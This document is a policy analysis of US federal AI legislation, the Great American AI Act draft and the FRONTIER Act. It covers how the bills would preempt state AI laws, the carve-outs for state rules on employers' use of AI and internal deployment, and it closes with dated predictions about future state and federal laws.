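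State privacy laws protect shoppers and leave out workers, and the SECURE Data Act, a federal privacy bill, could end California's protection for employees. The Great American AI Act would reverse this pattern. It would stop states from regulating the development of models, which could endanger anyone, but let them keep protecting workers from the software their employers use. The draft would also create a federal requirement that employers describe the AI, estimate the share of job losses it caused, and report any retraining they offered when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff.

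The most likely reason is that broader preemption had already failed. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state rules for AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, which would probably have blocked most of the laws on hiring software. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. Supporters tried again that winter, but *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues* (Grande, 2025) reported that House leaders did not expect to fit a ban into the annual defense bill. McGuireWoods notes that 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress opposing a ban. Drafters who wanted a bill that could pass had good reason to ask for less. AI developers also gain more from uniform rules on models than from a weaker hiring law in Illinois.

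Unions probably did not win the exception in exchange for their support. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), labor, industry and civil society groups opposed the draft.

The boundary between developing and using a model would leave it unclear whether states could regulate internal deployment. The draft preserves state laws on activities "upon or after" deployment. If deployment means releasing a model to others, a state rule on a laboratory's private use might not survive, because that use comes before deployment. The state keeps its power if internal use counts as deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to affect the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws most, and warns that some laws on employment software also put duties on developers before release. In the first two cases federal rules would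 replace much of what the states lost, because the draft has its own requirements on internal use.

The sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It drops the three-year limit on preemption but preempts laws on fewer subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still regulate companies that use AI, "including via consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal, or privacy laws". The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't name labor law, and an employer's lawyer would surely point out the omission.

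A company that builds a model only for internal use also counts as a developer under the bill. If Ana's retailer trained its own warehouse model, and a state required the makers of such models to report injuries the models caused, the retailer could argue that the state was regulating a developer's incident reports. A state could reduce that risk by requiring every employer to report such injuries, whatever software it used, because the bill preserves laws that apply generally.

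The July bill omits the June draft's workforce provisions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, neither of which handles labor law. Zweifel-Keegan notes that both lead sponsors sit on the subcommittee for commerce, manufacturing and trade. Members of a commerce committee were willing to draft a disclosure rule for layoffs, but they left it out of the bill they hoped to pass. This fits the view that an issue fares worse when the committee in charge has no jurisdiction over it.

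Neither version is close to becoming law. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the June draft was unlikely to pass the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will expire when the current session ends.

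### Predictions

The following predictions are inferences from a few cases, several of which copied one another, so none of them deserves great confidence.

1. **By December 31, 2027, at most one of the 23 states whose privacy laws exempt workers will have removed the exemption.** This follows from the view that copied text stays in place. Two or more states extending their privacy laws to employees would refute it. A separate AI law that covers jobs, like Colorado's, would not.

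2. **Most state companion-chatbot laws passed in 2027 will exempt chatbots that a business uses internally.** The prediction would be wrong if half or more of these laws covered them. If fewer than four states pass such a law, the result will mean little either way.

3. **By December 31, 2027, no US state will require employers in general to get workers' consent before training AI on recordings of their work.** One such law would refute this. Laws limited to performers or to biometric data would not count, since both already exist. If a state does pass one, the feature about organization suggests that a union will have made it a priority.

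4. **Every US frontier-safety law passed by December 31, 2028 will cover catastrophic risks from developers' internal use, and none will give the developers' staff rights over how AI evaluates them.** A law limited to released models would refute the first half and suggest that California's choice mattered more than fear of catastrophe. A frontier law with rights for evaluated staff would refute the second.

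5. **If Congress passes a law that preempts state AI rules by December 31, 2028, it will leave states free to regulate how employers use AI.** A federal ban on state laws about hiring or management software would refute this, and would suggest that the exception in the 2026 drafts was only a bargaining position. A federal privacy law that ended Californians' rights over their data at work would not refute it, but it would show that workers can keep their protection in one bill and lose it in another.
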